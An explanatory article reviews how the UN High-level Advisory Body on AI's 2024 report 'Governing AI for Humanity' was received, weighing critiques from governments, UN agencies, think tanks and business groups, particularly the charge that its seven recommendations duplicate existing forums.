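# Reception and critiques of the UN advisory body's 2024 report on AI governance

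## What the Advisory Body proposed and which text its critics were answering

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) is the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, an expert group that UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed in October 2023. It covers how countries could govern artificial intelligence together. The Advisory Body published it on 19 September 2024, with seven recommendations for new UN institutions and programmes. Governments, business groups, human rights organisations, researchers from the Global South and people worried about catastrophe have all criticised it, often for opposite reasons.

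A fair amount of that criticism predates the report. Some critics were responding to a presentation to diplomats in March 2024, and others to a draft that leaked in July. Whether their objections apply to the final text depends on what changed before publication.

### Who wrote it and on what terms

According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the Advisory Body had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Carme Artigas, who had run AI policy in the Spanish government, and James Manyika, a Google executive, co-chaired it. Its members included Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI, and Hiroaki Kitano, who held the same post at Sony. All members served in a personal capacity, so the recommendations do not commit OpenAI or Spain.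 Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, also sat on the body, and his office housed its secretariat. Critics who suspect that UN headquarters shaped the recommendations to expand its own role can point to that arrangement.

In his terms of reference, Guterres asked for two reports. The first, due by the end of 2023, was to analyse the options. The second, due by 31 August 2024, could include detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI. He also told members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures and the prerogatives of states, regions and industry. It is hard to design a new AI agency without encroaching on the several agencies that already work on the subject, and the charges of duplication and timidity both stem from this tension in the mandate.

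The final report opens with the caveat that it represents a "majority consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm "broad, but not unilateral" agreement, presumably meaning "unanimous". Readers therefore can't attribute a particular sentence to a particular member, or conclude that no member argued for a proposal because the report omits it.

### The seven recommendations

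The Advisory Body based its proposals on three gaps in AI governance. The first was representation. Of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, seven countries had joined all and 118 had joined none. The second was coordination, both among these initiatives and inside the UN. The third was implementation, because commitments often led to little action. The recommendations are meant to fill these gaps, and several refer to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the UN's development targets for 2030.

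| No. | Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | International scientific panel on AI | Independent experts would report every year on what AI can do, its opportunities and its risks, with quarterly digests on AI for the SDGs and extra reports when new risks appear. |
| 2 | Policy dialogue on AI governance | Governments and other stakeholders would meet twice a year alongside existing UN meetings to compare policies, discuss the panel's findings and, if they wish, share serious incidents. |
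| 3 | AI standards exchange | Standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions and technical standards, evaluate them and look for missing ones. |
| 4 | Capacity development network | Centres affiliated with the UN would train officials and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to expertise, computing power and data. |
| 5 | Global fund for AI | Public and private donors would pay, in money or in kind, for computing, data sets, models and testing tools in countries that cannot obtain them. |
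| 6 | Global AI data framework | A UN agency would start work on shared principles for training data, with model agreements and data trusts (arrangements in which trustees control access to pooled data). |
| 7 | AI office in the UN Secretariat | A small unit reporting to the Secretary-General would support the other six, talk to outside groups and advise the Secretary-General. |

None of the Advisory Body's proposals would let anyone inspect, license or punish an AI developer. States would share information about incidents voluntarily, and the Advisory Body wrote that the results of the data framework need not be binding law. It did not recommend an international AI agency because it judged that the case for one with powers of verification and enforcement had not been made, and that states were reluctant to pay for one. It said graver risks might change that conclusion.

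### Three terms in the dispute

A process is multilateral when governments decide. UN member states negotiated the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, in this way during 2024; companies and campaigners could comment, but states settled the text. A process is multistakeholder when companies, technical experts and civil society decide or shape the result together with governments, as in the Internet Governance Forum, where all these groups discuss internet policy.

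The choice between multistakeholder and intergovernmental governance has become a geopolitical dispute. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024), a report for the development news outlet Devex, described the United States and its allies defending the multistakeholder model. It reported that China wanted more government control and that a Chinese diplomat called for a process that was "member state-driven and based on consensus". The Advisory Body's proposals do not fit neatly into either model. Its policy dialogue is explicitly both intergovernmental and multistakeholder, and its standards exchange would include companies and civil society, but its AI office would answer to the Secretary-General.

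A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject without a single body in charge. Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives an example from AI in *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* (2024). In his account, a Japanese project in the G7 group of rich democracies converged with talks between the US and the EU, and with promises the White House had obtained from leading AI developers, to produce the Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI. The G7 endorsed the code, and by May 2024 so had a wider group of 53 nations. Meanwhile, the OECD was tracking national policies and new safety institutes were learning to test models. Kerry considers this decentralized arrangement a strength because coalitions can form quickly and the failure of one forum does not cause the others to fail.

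The Advisory Body called much the same landscape a "patchwork" full of gaps. But it also used the term "regime complex", saying its AI office might serve as a node within one and, "ambitiously", link networks together. Both sides therefore accept that the complex exists, but they disagree about whether it needs a hub and whether that hub should be at the UN.

### From the interim report to the Compact

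The members first met on 27 October 2023 and published their first report, *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023), before the end of December. It promised an approach as "agile, networked, flexible" as the technology, and set out five principles and seven functions that international governance should perform. These functions are different from the seven recommendations of September 2024. The interim report left open which institutions should perform them, which probably made it easier to like.

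The Advisory Body then held consultations through the first half of 2024. It counted more than 250 written submissions, 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with over 500 experts, and more than 40 meetings, from Davos to the Moscow State Institute of International Relations. Members met in Geneva from 11 to 13 March, and on 25 March the body briefed UN member states on its thinking so far.

Lynch saw a copy of that presentation. The Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel that would report every six months and give early warning of risks, a high-level contact group that would meet once a year, and a technical forum outside the UN for harmonising standards. It also proposed a public-private partnership on capacity building, a small AI office, and a global fund starting with $10 billion. The US government responded in a confidential paper to other governments, which Lynch reported on 25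 April. American officials called "any proposals for new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature.

A draft of the Global Digital Compact dated 1 April, a week after the briefing, already included a scientific panel and a much smaller fund. Governments were negotiating parts of the package almost six months before the Advisory Body published its final text. Fiona Alexander, a former US Commerce Department official, took this as a sign of bad faith in *UN Attempts AI Power Grab. The West Is Unhappy* (2024), a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis. She wrote that the core proposals "mysteriously appeared" in the Compact while the body was still debating its draft. She is right about the sequence, but it is little evidence of bad faith, since the body had shown its proposals to every member state in March and the Compact's drafters could have taken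 them from there.

Alexander read a draft dated 7 July 2024. The final report came out on 19 September, nearly three weeks past its deadline. On 22 September, heads of state adopted the Compact as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future, after more than ten states had objected to earlier wording, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted*. The Compact committed them to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, both of which have since been established.

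### Which critic answered which text

Kerry and Alexander wrote about the July draft. Two of the fullest responses to the published report came within two weeks of its release. One was Timcke's *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's "Governing AI for Humanity"* (2024), from Research ICT Africa, a think tank in Cape Town. The other was *The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), from Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation that had followed the process closely. Global Partners Digital had already assessed the interim report in April, together with the European Center for Non-profit Law, in *AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024).

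Some responses published after the final report address a different text. *Responsible AI Governance* (2024), an academic response, went online in December 2024, three months after the final report, but responds to the interim one. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC 2025) commented clause by clause on draft rules for setting up the panel and the dialogue, which diplomats had written rather than the Advisory Body.

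| Critic | Date | Text answered |
|---|---|---|
| Canales and colleagues | April 2024 | Interim report, December 2023 |
| US government, in Lynch | April 2024 | Proposals in the briefing of 25 March 2024 |
| Alexander, for CEPA | July 2024 | July draft |
| Kerry | August 2024 | July draft |
| Timcke | September 2024 | Final report |
| Global Partners Digital | September 2024 | Final report, compared with the interim report |
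| *Responsible AI Governance* | December 2024 | Interim report |
| ICC | 2025 | Draft UN rules for the panel and the dialogue |

### How much of the early criticism still applies

The UN never published the July draft, so any comparison relies on the passages that critics quoted or summarised. On that evidence, the final report is almost the same as the draft. The seven proposals Alexander listed match the seven final recommendations: a scientific panel with annual reports, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, a standards exchange, a capacity network, a fund, a data framework and an AI office. She placed the office in New York, while the final report puts it in the Secretariat without naming a city.

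Kerry quoted more of the draft, and almost all of what he quoted is in the final text. The final text keeps the "global governance deficit", the patchwork "still nascent and full of gaps", the count of 118 excluded countries, and the claim that the need for global governance is "irrefutable". It also keeps the plan for the standards exchange to evaluate standards as well as collect them, one of the functions that sounded to Kerry like setting global rules. His quotations show only one small difference, which is that the policy forum would set the framework for "global cooperation" in his version of the draft and for "international cooperation" in the final text.

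His objections therefore carry over to the published report, with one exception. Kerry complained that the drafters called global governance irrefutable without establishing why. In the final text, the reasons immediately follow that word: AI's raw materials come from all over the world, companies deploy general-purpose systems across borders, and the technology concentrates power and wealth globally. These sentences may have been missing in July, or Kerry may not have thought they amounted to an argument. He could still reply that they show a need for countries to cooperate, which he grants, and that cooperation is different from governance.

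The American paper is more out of date, because the proposals changed more between March and September. The Advisory Body dropped the $10 billion figure and finally recommended a fund without naming a sum. The panel's main report became annual. US officials had doubted that such a panel could reach consensus on technical questions, but under its final mandate the panel only has to identify where scientists agree and where they need more research, so that objection is now much weaker. The Advisory Body also softened its language about the UN's own role. The March presentation put the UN "at the heart" of a networked approach, while the final report describes it as an "enabling connector" that should sometimes step aside. The texts don't show whether American pressure caused any of these changes. The general objection that new bodies of any kind were premature applies to the final report as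 much as it did to the briefing.

Alexander's case was largely about procedure. Her complaint that nobody had posted the report no longer applied once the UN published it. Her claim that the body ignored "most if not all" of the feedback it received is harder to judge. A long annex lists consultation meetings but doesn't show whether the body acted on what it heard. The changes since March suggest that it took some feedback into account, but they came mostly on points where a powerful government had objected, which would not reassure the civil society groups she was defending. Her attack on the "silence procedure", under which a text passes unless a state objects by a deadline, concerned the Compact, not the Advisory Body's report.

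Criticisms of the final report also need checking against its text. Timcke called the decision to "bracket off" weaponry a significant error. That criticism is fair as applied to the recommendations, none of which deals with weapons, and the Advisory Body wanted the AI office to focus on civilian uses. But elsewhere in the report, its members asked for red lines against letting AI select and engage targets on its own, and urged states to act on the call for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

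Kerry and Global Partners Digital both preferred the interim report to the final one, for nearly opposite reasons. Kerry thought the Advisory Body had broken its promise of agility by adding new UN functions on top of networks that already worked. Global Partners Digital thought the body had retreated from the hard work of aligning norms and offered something closer to a "plug-in".

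## The charge that it duplicated existing forums

In the spring of 2024, before Kerry made a similar complaint, American officials told other governments that the Advisory Body wanted to add UN machinery on top of networks that already worked. Some of the UN's own agencies were saying it too. Together, these critics argued that existing bodies already do the jobs proposed for new ones, that another layer would cost money, take up diplomats' time and blur who is responsible for what, and that small groups of countries act faster than an assembly of 193. If all that is true, the UN should strengthen existing bodies rather than create new ones.

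But the critics meant different things by "existing bodies". UN agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) meant themselves. They have about as many member states as the UN does, so the premise about small groups doesn't support their case. Kerry mostly meant bodies outside the UN, like the OECD and the G7. A new UN forum could easily duplicate ITU's work without duplicating the OECD's, or the reverse. The premise about cost is the least developed of the three. Neither Kerry nor the American officials, in the passages that Lynch quotes from their paper, estimate what the duplication would cost.

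### The American paper of April 2024

The officials mainly objected that it was premature to propose new UN mechanisms without "a clearer understanding and fulsome consensus" on where existing agencies fell short. In the meantime, they wanted to divide the work among existing agencies by subject. The Food and Agriculture Organization could study AI and food security, and the World Meteorological Organization could study weather and climate forecasting. UNESCO, ITU and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) were already exploring capacity building. According to Lynch, the US and other delegations also thought a new UN forum on AI could duplicate the Internet Governance Forum and the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process on technology and development that dates from 2003.

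They thought a scientific panel was "potentially counterproductive" because they doubted it could reach consensus. This objection concerns feasibility rather than duplication. If experts can't agree on the state of AI, no existing body has produced an agreement for the panel to duplicate.

The US also had its own resolution on AI to protect, which the General Assembly had adopted in March 2024 with more than 120 co-sponsors. The officials warned other governments not to read it as "identifying gaps and calling for new functions". The Advisory Body later came close to reading it that way. It cited this resolution and a second one from July as signs that leading AI nations accepted the need to address gaps in representation, and added that the UN could be the place to do it.

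The Americans had a good point about the order of steps. The Advisory Body acknowledged that people it consulted had asked for a more detailed analysis of existing efforts and their gaps. It offered a survey of the landscape that it expected to be out of date within months, and it listed a "global AI policy landscape review" among the first-year tasks of the proposed AI office. That review might have shown whether the UN needed a new office, but it would not begin until the office existed.

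But it is also easy to keep calling something "premature" for a long time. In the passages Lynch quotes, the officials don't describe any finding that would have changed their minds. Chris Lu, the ambassador who oversaw the American side of the Compact talks, was milder in public. He said the US was reviewing the proposals to make sure they strengthened existing UN bodies and did not create "duplicative functions".

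### The envoy and the agencies

Diplomats told Lynch that the Compact negotiations had started a "turf war" inside the UN between Gill, the technology envoy, and agencies that said they were already doing what he proposed. ITU has run the annual AI for Good summit since 2017, and all 193 UNESCO member states adopted the agency's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021.

The agencies set out their side in the *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) of the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination, which brings together the heads of UN organisations. An inter-agency working group of more than 40 UN entities, led by ITU and UNESCO, drafted the paper, partly as a contribution to the Advisory Body's work. The paper lists the functions that AI governance needs, including research, standard-setting, capacity building and monitoring, and says that the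 UN entities surveyed had already tested them. It calls building on the UN's current initiatives crucial, but also admits that the UN system had to get better at coordinating itself.

The Advisory Body used the same white paper. It counted 27 UN-related instruments that might apply to AI, 23 of them binding, and 29 more documents specifically about AI, none of them binding. The agencies saw this sort of list as a foundation, but the Advisory Body thought it showed an ad hoc response with no overall strategy.

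The list of documents shows activity, but it can't settle the charge of duplication. The Advisory Body had a better argument, based on how agencies connect to governments. ITU deals with telecommunications ministries, UNESCO with ministries of education and culture, and the International Labour Organization with labour ministries. None of these agencies or their national counterparts has a mandate for AI as a whole.

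Member states later sided with the agencies on who should run the Scientific Panel's secretariat. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the decision in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026). When governments set up the panel, they were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the successor to Gill's office, and turned instead to the inter-agency working group that ITU and UNESCO lead.

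Oweke says UN entities quarrel because donor money is shrinking, so they fight over mandates and lobby governments to take negotiating positions that favour them. This is some evidence for the premise about cost, because every new body joins the same competition. It is also a reason to discount what both parties said in 2024, since an agency that claims a job is already being done has a budget to defend, and an envoy who disagrees stands to gain one.

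### Kerry's case against a superstructure

Kerry accepts that AI needs international cooperation but disputes that the Advisory Body found a gap to fill. In its interim report, the body had promised to start from functions and then look for the ones nobody was performing. In his reading, the July draft identified real gaps in access to AI, but it did not identify which functions were missing for managing risks and aligning national policies, and the "governance deficit" rested on little more than assertion.

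In its final text, the Advisory Body partly answers this objection by pointing out that no global mechanism exists through which standards bodies, scientific initiatives and capacity-building programmes can coordinate their work. This gap is real but rather small. Kerry could answer that organisations coordinate when they have reason to. The OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of 29 governments, combined their AI work in 2024 without a UN office bringing them together.

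He then argues that the G7 can act quickly. Its members have the most advanced AI, so they have the most urgent need to act and the resources to do it, and like-minded countries agree faster. He cites OECD definitions that were later used in EU law and General Assembly resolutions, and a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI from a panel that the British government appointed.

Events since then partly support him on speed. Countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to commission that report in November 2023 and had an interim version by May 2024. The UN's Scientific Panel first met in March 2026, almost a year and a half after the advisory body's final report, and published preliminary findings only four months later, in July. The slow part was getting 193 states to agree on having a panel and on who should sit on it.

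Finally, Kerry borrows the idea of "polycentric governance", meaning governance with many centres of decision, from the economist Elinor Ostrom. He thinks it suits AI better than it suits climate change, because climate scientists have a vast stock of observations, whereas most of the data about AI is either unknown or held by a small group of experts. He therefore considers the field "far from ripe for centralized governance".

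The comparison with climate can equally support the Advisory Body's case for an independent panel. If a few companies hold most of the facts about AI, governments outside those companies' home countries have a greater need for such a panel, as the Advisory Body argued. The word "superstructure" also overstates the proposal, since none of the seven recommendations would let the UN give orders to the OECD or the G7. Kerry allows that an AI office might make sense as "a facilitator rather than a policymaker", and the proposed office's mandate to support, advise and do outreach mostly fits that role.

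The report's details support his argument better. The first topic that the Advisory Body suggested for the office's work on the policy dialogue was "the articulation of risk thresholds and safety frameworks across jurisdictions". An office that prepares governments' discussions of how much risk is too much will have some influence on the answer.

### The count of 118 countries

The final report counts 118 countries that are party to none of the seven initiatives it sampled, but Kerry thinks this count misses the indirect ways countries take part. The G7, for example, invites leaders from the African Union and elsewhere to its summits. He lists 19 Global South countries that belong to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, back the Hiroshima code, or signed the Bletchley Declaration. He also notes that every UN member state took part in adopting UNESCO's recommendation.

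The list of 19 countries weakens the Advisory Body's figure of 118 much less than it seems to. According to the public lists of signatories, 16 of the 19 had joined at least one of the seven initiatives in the sample, so the Advisory Body had never counted them among the 118. The other three, Brunei, Laos and Thailand, had backed the Hiroshima code. Counting that as participation would lower the figure to 115.

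The other two examples don't support his case much either. An invitation to the African Union gives its 55 member countries one representative between them, and the Advisory Body had said it would not count a country just because it belonged to the African Union or the EU. UNESCO's recommendation does show that countries outside the G7 have had a say on AI, but UNESCO is a UN agency with universal membership, the kind of forum the Advisory Body wanted more of.

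A better objection concerns the other half of the statistic, the seven countries that the Advisory Body found in every initiative. They are the members of the G7, and one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so no other country could have taken part in all of them. The sample also combines initiatives that belong to standing organisations with others that were open only to invited guests, as the Advisory Body conceded in a footnote.

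The count of 118 countries in none of the initiatives holds up against this objection, as does their uneven geographic distribution. They included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 25 of the 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group, but none of the 29 in the Western group. The count is not evidence that absence harmed these countries. To support that claim, the Advisory Body observed that subjects such as access to computing power and the governance of training data were relatively scarce on the agendas of the major initiatives. It also granted that some selectivity was understandable at an early stage. Several of the initiatives are open to new members, though countries that join late sign a text that others wrote, and the Advisory Body doubted that enough countries would join quickly enough.

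### What a regime complex costs

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had already argued for a decentralised system in March 2024, when they responded to the interim report in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*. They gave three reasons. AI needs progress on several fronts at once, which no single institution could manage. Different problems call for different memberships, so some forums should be universal and others small. Overlapping institutions can also make progress through voluntary agreements while treaties remain out of reach.

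This is close to Kerry's view, but Klein and Patrick also describe the drawbacks. A system without central coordination tends towards incoherence, with gaps in some places and redundancy in others. It also lets countries choose the forum they like best, or set up a rival to one they dislike. If Klein and Patrick are right, duplication is a normal feature of the arrangement that Kerry defends. He calls it resilience when the OECD and the G7 overlap, and it is hard to see why a UN body in the same network should count only as waste.

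Klein and Patrick reached different conclusions for different functions. They found no existing international institution that could be adapted to build scientific understanding. The Global Partnership on AI had hoped to fill this role, but it admitted only countries that endorsed the OECD's principles, which limited its growth. They thought a new standing body would probably grow out of the Bletchley report. For standards, they preferred to build AI competence in existing organisations, and they expected anything that all UN members could accept to reflect the lowest common denominator.

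Klein and Patrick also offer a better example of the advantages of small groups than any of Kerry's. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its members set demanding standards and rated other countries against them. Banks grew wary of the countries that failed, and eventually the International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council accepted the standards too. Klein and Patrick think democracies could do something similar for AI. They warn that rivals such as the BRICS group could copy the method, and that poorer countries might see it as another set of rules from powerful countries.

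### Testing the seven recommendations

Whether the Advisory Body duplicated anything depends on the recommendation. For each one, the table lists the nearest body or programme that existed when the final report came out, and what that body or programme would have needed in order to do the proposed job.

| Recommendation | Nearest existing body | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scientific panel | The Bletchley report on the safety of advanced AI | Permanence, a mandate beyond safety, and backing from more than about 30 governments |
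| 2. Policy dialogue | Internet Governance Forum; the AI summits | A specific mandate for AI (the Forum); open membership (the summits) |
| 3. Standards exchange | The standards bodies ISO, IEC, IEEE and ITU | A shared register and agreed definitions |
| 4. Capacity network | Programmes at UNDP, UNESCO and ITU; a Swiss-launched computing network | Links between them, and centres in every region |
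| 5. Global fund | Joint SDG Fund; the World Bank's Digital Development Partnership | A mandate to pay for AI capacity in particular |
| 6. Data framework | UN bodies for trade law, statistics and intellectual property | A mandate for AI training data as a whole |
| 7. AI office | The inter-agency working group; the technology envoy's office | A mandate to support the other six proposals |

The charge of duplication is fairly easy to answer for the UN scientific panel. The Advisory Body asked the panel to build on the Bletchley report, which began as an ad hoc exercise without set procedures. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who directed that report, now co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel's first findings cover agriculture, education, culture and child safety as well as the science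 and security of AI. Some repetition on the dangers of advanced models is inevitable, but a farm ministry would learn little about agriculture from a report on AI safety.

The charge is harder to judge in the case of the dialogue. The Advisory Body was right that in 2024 the UN had no regular, mandated talks on AI governance open to every state. But ITU held its own dialogue in Geneva on 10 July 2025, while diplomats were still negotiating the UN's. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) report in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* that ITU organised the meeting with 53 UN entities and that people from around 170 countries took part. The UN's Global Dialogue first met a year later, in the same city and alongside the same ITU summit. Delegations from 163 countries came, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

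The figures aren't quite comparable, since ITU's includes countries represented only by companies or academics. Still, they give some support to the charge that the Global Dialogue is redundant. Its defenders have to point to its mandate, which does differ. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the Scientific Panel must present its findings at every Dialogue. The co-chairs of the second one must also hold talks among governments to agree on priorities, which will feed into a review of the Compact in September 2027. ITU could invite ministers to Geneva, but the General Assembly had given it no such assignment. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) offered the results of the agency's own meeting as an input to the UN's.

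The fund and the data framework duplicate little. The Advisory Body found that the Joint SDG Fund's programme for digital transformation had paid for only one project, worth $250,000. The World Bank's partnership was much larger but concentrated on areas such as broadband and public digital infrastructure. The Advisory Body suggested starting work on the data framework at an existing agency, the UN Commission on International Trade Law. The standards exchange overlaps more, because the standards bodies already have ways of working together.

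Capacity building is the most crowded field. UNESCO helps countries assess how ready they are for AI, ITU and UNDP run training programmes, and other UN institutes train officials and researchers. The Advisory Body proposed linking these efforts. Yet Kerry wants the UN to be active in this area more than in any other, and the American officials were happiest with its work here. Both seem to have minded duplication less where they liked the purpose of the work.

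The charge of duplication is strongest against the proposed AI office. The UN already had a working group on AI with more than 40 members and an envoy with a staff. The office's main new task would have been to support bodies that did not exist yet. The Advisory Body argued, plausibly, that one office would have lower overheads than separate support from different organisations. But when the panel needed a secretariat, governments decided that the working group was sufficient.

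### The Advisory Body's reply

The final report's general answer is that the large number of forums is the problem its recommendations address. The Advisory Body warned that regional and selective initiatives might develop incompatible rules, and that scattered efforts inside the UN "invite overlaps". Its diagram of the field shows the proposed bodies alongside the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe and the AI summits, with the UN as the "enabling connector". In paragraph 188, the Advisory Body says its proposal for an AI office reflects a "clear-eyed assessment" of where the UN can lead, fill gaps or help others coordinate, and of "where it should step aside".

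The paragraph doesn't name any subject on which the UN should step aside, so an official at ITU or the OECD would learn from it only that the UN meant to be modest. A list of such subjects would have answered much of the duplication charge, but it would also have caused several disputes with the agencies and governments concerned, which may be why there isn't one.

A connector also depends on other organizations wanting to be connected. The Advisory Body said many of those it consulted had asked for the UN to provide "soft coordination" among existing initiatives. But the OECD and the G7 are free to ignore the UN, so only experience could show how useful a connector would be.

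### More forums in 2025 and 2026

The field has not become tidier since then. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* calls it "increasingly fragmented and rapidly expanding". Two years earlier, also at Brookings, Kerry had praised the strength of the existing networks. New forums have kept appearing, and their subjects overlap. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes talks in 2026 in which France involved India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt. The talks covered sharing information about AI incidents, a task the Advisory Body had given to its policy dialogue.

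The UN has clearly added to the workload of small foreign ministries, which supports the premise that new forums burden governments. These ministries now have to follow its Global Dialogue as well as the summits, the ITU meetings and other forums.

The premise that existing bodies were already doing the job has fared worse. The networks that Kerry believed were coordinating themselves well in 2024 have become more fragmented after two more years of growth. Brookings describes the July 2026 Dialogue as the first time that every UN member state had come together in an international forum on AI. The attendance figures suggest that about 30 of them were absent, but no earlier summit or club had even invited all 193. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, go further and call it a rare opportunity at a time when avenues for international cooperation are "shrinking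 rapidly". Those avenues could be shrinking even as the number of meetings grows, if the new meetings are increasingly among friendly countries.

On balance, the growth in forums has weakened the charge against the panel and the dialogue, provided that the dialogue does connect the others. Its organisers have at least tried to make it do so. Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the first co-chairs, presented it as a universal forum, and Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* lists connecting existing initiatives among its aims. The programme, which appears in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, had a session on how different initiatives could complement each other and another titled "Dialogue of Dialogues". Holding such sessions does not establish a division of labour, and the co-chairs reported in their summary that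 views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

Some people want the Dialogue to do much more than connect existing efforts. Before the Dialogue first met, the Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) advised against another declaration of principles. It proposed gathering the scattered initiatives into a single framework that governments could negotiate, with annexes and a common approach to evaluating the most advanced models. That would reduce duplication more than anything in the final report. But it would also be much closer to the superstructure that Kerry objected to, and it would need the agreement of the US government, which has since gone from complaining about duplication to rejecting global governance of AI altogether. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May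 2027.

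## What business groups objected to

Trade associations published very little about the final report, and no major AI company seems to have commented on it publicly. They commented earlier, on the interim report in spring 2024, and later, on the draft rules for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in 2025. The closest thing to a business reaction in September 2024 came from ANSI, which coordinates private standard-setting in the United States. Four days after the report came out, ANSI posted *UN Releases Proposed Framework for Global AI Governance* (2024), which summarised the proposed standards exchange without objecting to it.

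Business groups' silence on the final report was probably because it was only advice, whereas governments were about to vote on the Compact and then on the rules for the new bodies, so lobbyists' time was better spent on those votes. Business views on most of the seven recommendations therefore have to be inferred from comments on other texts.

### Regulating uses or regulating technology

The US Council for International Business (USCIB) responded favourably to the interim report. JoAnn Stonier of Mastercard, who chaired its digital policy committee, said members appreciated the attention to AI's opportunities. Its main request was for a "risk-based approach", in which companies assess AI's impact in a specific use or deployment rather than the risk of the technology in the abstract. On this view, a language model that drafts marketing copy should be treated differently from the same model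 screening job applicants. USCIB also wanted governments to recognise that developers and deployers of AI systems have different responsibilities, since often only the deployer knows what the system is for.

Business groups that ask for this may still accept some rules. In a draft of its general position on AI, ICC (2024) agreed that developers and deployers of high-risk systems should have to manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. It also recommended that everyone adopt the OECD's definition of an AI system, so that companies would not have to work out country by country whether their products count as AI.

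The risk-based approach is hard to apply to general-purpose models because they don't have a specific use when their developers release them. USCIB cited the EU's AI Act as an example of the approach, alongside the OECD's principles and a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST. But the Act departs from USCIB's principle by also regulating general-purpose models as such, with extra attention to those that may pose "systemic risks".

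The Advisory Body also departed from the approach of assessing AI by its use, though only when discussing the future. It listed the prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems" among the developments that might justify a stronger international agency. In a footnote, it suggested that governments and other stakeholders could debate a ban on developing such systems. Being uncontrollable or uncontainable is a property of the system, regardless of its use. The disagreement is about whether the worst harms depend on the setting in which people use a system or on what the system can do in any setting. If they depend on what the system can do, assessing one deployment at a time will miss them.

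### What CTA and WITSA feared

The most hostile comments came from the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), an American trade group, and WITSA, an international federation of technology associations. According to the summary WITSA (2024) posted on 2 April, the two groups supported global dialogue but said that regulating the development and deployment of AI was "well beyond the UN's international role". They warned against a new supervisory organisation, which they said would raise compliance costs, and against any mandate forcing companies to publish their models or disclose trade secrets. They also told the UN not to rush to develop international standards before it understood how existing efforts were working.

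The final report contains little of what business groups feared. Its proposals would not have the UN supervise companies or require companies to hand over their models. The Advisory Body received so many submissions that it is impossible to tell whether this submission influenced the report.

Other associations wanted roughly what the Advisory Body went on to recommend. ACT, which represents small software developers, wrote in *AI Body Interim Report Feedback* (2024) that the UN "can and should provide a forum" for countries to share good practice, which is a fair description of the policy dialogue. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, or CCIA (2024), asked for a "balanced approach" and saw an opportunity to align governments on capacity building. Business groups did not all agree, and they objected mostly to things the UN might do later.

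### A panel that only summarises

By 2025 the associations had a first draft of the General Assembly's resolution to comment on. Under that draft, the Scientific Panel would provide "evidence-based scientific assessments". ICC wanted the text to state clearly that the Panel would do no new research, only collate and distil work from bodies such as the OECD and the AI safety institutes. It also asked what was meant by "model biases", which the Panel was supposed to identify, and apparently wanted to replace the phrase with "other challenges and proposed solutions".

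The technology industry association CCIA (2025) marked up the same draft. In its version, the Panel would "promote" scientific "understanding" rather than "provide" "assessments", and would build on existing research. CCIA also added the purpose "to facilitate cross-border access to AI services" to a clause on making national rules interoperable. This turns a technical aim into a trade one.

There is a good case for limiting the Panel to existing research. It is cheaper and quicker, and it reduces the risk, raised by ICC, that the Panel would contradict other official scientific bodies, such as the one advising the EU's AI Office. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Advisory Body's main precedent, also assesses published work rather than running its own experiments.

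The Advisory Body wanted a panel partly because AI companies know so much more about AI than everyone else. A panel that can only summarise existing research depends on what others choose to publish, and for the most advanced models the publishers are often the developers. The Advisory Body also suggested that the Panel might commission research on when a stronger agency would become necessary.

ICC proposed putting company scientists on the Panel because many AI breakthroughs come from the private sector. CCIA called industry representation "essential". But if the Panel can't investigate for itself, it will learn about unpublished work largely from members whose employers did that work, and who may not be free to discuss it.

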